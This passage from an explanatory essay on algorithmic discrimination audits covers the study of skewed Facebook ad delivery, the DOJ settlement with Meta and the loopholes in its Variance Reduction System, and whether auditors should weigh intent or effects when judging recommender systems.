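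Competition between advertisers also affected who saw an ad. The same ad's audience was over 55% men on the smallest budgets and under 45% on the largest. Apparently, women were more expensive to reach and low-budget ads lost those auctions, which can skew an audience toward men even if no advertiser prefers them.

The experiments cover only the researchers' own ads, and in the tests of race, about a tenth of deliveries fell outside the areas used to estimate race. Ali and colleagues do not claim that every skew is wrong, and they distinguish ads for cosmetics from ads for jobs and housing, where skewed delivery may be illegal. They also found no evidence that anyone at Facebook wanted lumber jobs to go to white men. Their result is a good reason to raise the 0.05 in the worked example, because software that can steer an ad that looks like a blank white square, based on an image people can't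 see, could plausibly steer a new account based on its name.

### The settlement and its loopholes

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had accused Facebook of housing discrimination shortly before the paper appeared, and Facebook had replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system played a part. The Justice Department took up the case and sued in June 2022, alleging in *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* that Meta's algorithms relied partly on legally protected characteristics. Meta settled the same day. It denied wrongdoing but paid $115,054, the highest penalty the law allowed (Reuters, 2022).

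Meta also agreed to build a "Variance Reduction System" for housing ads. The system compares the people who see an ad with those eligible to see it, and adjusts the ad's bids to bring the two closer. The measure is

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

summed over the groups. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but the ad goes 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is 0.1. For ads shown at least 1,000 times, the settlement required a variance by race of no more than 0.1 in 81% of cases. Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes, so the remedy itself depends on group labels.

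*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested the system by running the same ads with and without it. In all 18 tests of race, the variance was above 0.1 without the system and below 0.1 with it. But across those tests and another 18 for gender, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average with the system, and the cost per person reached rose by 12%. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, but in a smaller test the racial skew of those ads stayed above 0.1, about the same as without the system.

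The settlement's measure was also based on how often Meta showed an ad rather than how many people saw it, so showing an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfectly equal. Meta could also have met the 81% target while leaving out the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of political ads that Imana and colleagues used for illustration, the largest 19% received 79% of all views. They found no proof that Meta did this. Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

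European bodies have reached similar conclusions about job ads. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to stop it reinforcing gender stereotypes (Dotto, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, CNN). France's rights watchdog found indirect sex discrimination that October, a ruling Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

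### Whether auditors should look for intent at all

The Meta case supports auditing effects regardless of intent. Outsiders could measure who saw the ads, and the government obtained changes without an admission that anyone meant to discriminate. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that delivery systems should prevent discrimination whatever advertisers intend. Someone who never hears about a job loses the same opportunity whether a manager or a prediction model excluded them. A test that depends on intent also discourages companies from investigating their own systems, because a company that never measures a divide can't easily be accused of wanting it.

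US federal policy, by contrast, has been moving away from disparate-impact liability. The Justice Department removed it from one set of its civil rights regulations in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed removing its own disparate-impact rules for housing, which would leave courts to decide when such claims are valid (Lehman, *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, 2026). The Education Department went further in July and stopped treating unequal harm as discrimination unless it is intentional (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). Fourteen state attorneys general responded in September that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable, according to the NFHA (2026), a fair-housing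 organisation.

These laws mostly concern housing, work, credit and education. An audit of LinkedIn might fall within their scope because LinkedIn's suggestions affect who finds jobs, but a divide between circles of friends is harder to call a legal injury. The people involved also welcome some separation. Members of a small religious minority, for example, may join a platform mainly to find each other. An auditor who treated every in-group skew as a fault would recommend that the platform make this harder.

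Intent still matters for blame. Managers who order a divide deserve a different response from engineers who failed to foresee one, and a false public accusation of deliberate isolation can do serious damage. This distinction is less clear once a company knows about a divide and could reduce it. After the Meta settlement, the civil rights lawyer Peter Romer-Friedman told ProPublica that removing algorithmic bias had never been a question of feasibility but "a question of will."

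Intent also affects which remedy will work. If a recommender separates people because it maximises accepted suggestions, the company can change that goal and check whether the divide shrinks, but an operator who wants the divide will look for another way to keep it. Suppose a regulator required half of all suggestions to cross group lines, and counted them the way the Meta settlement counted ads. The operator could comply by showing Ana the same outsider 50 times, at the bottom of a list she never scrolls through.
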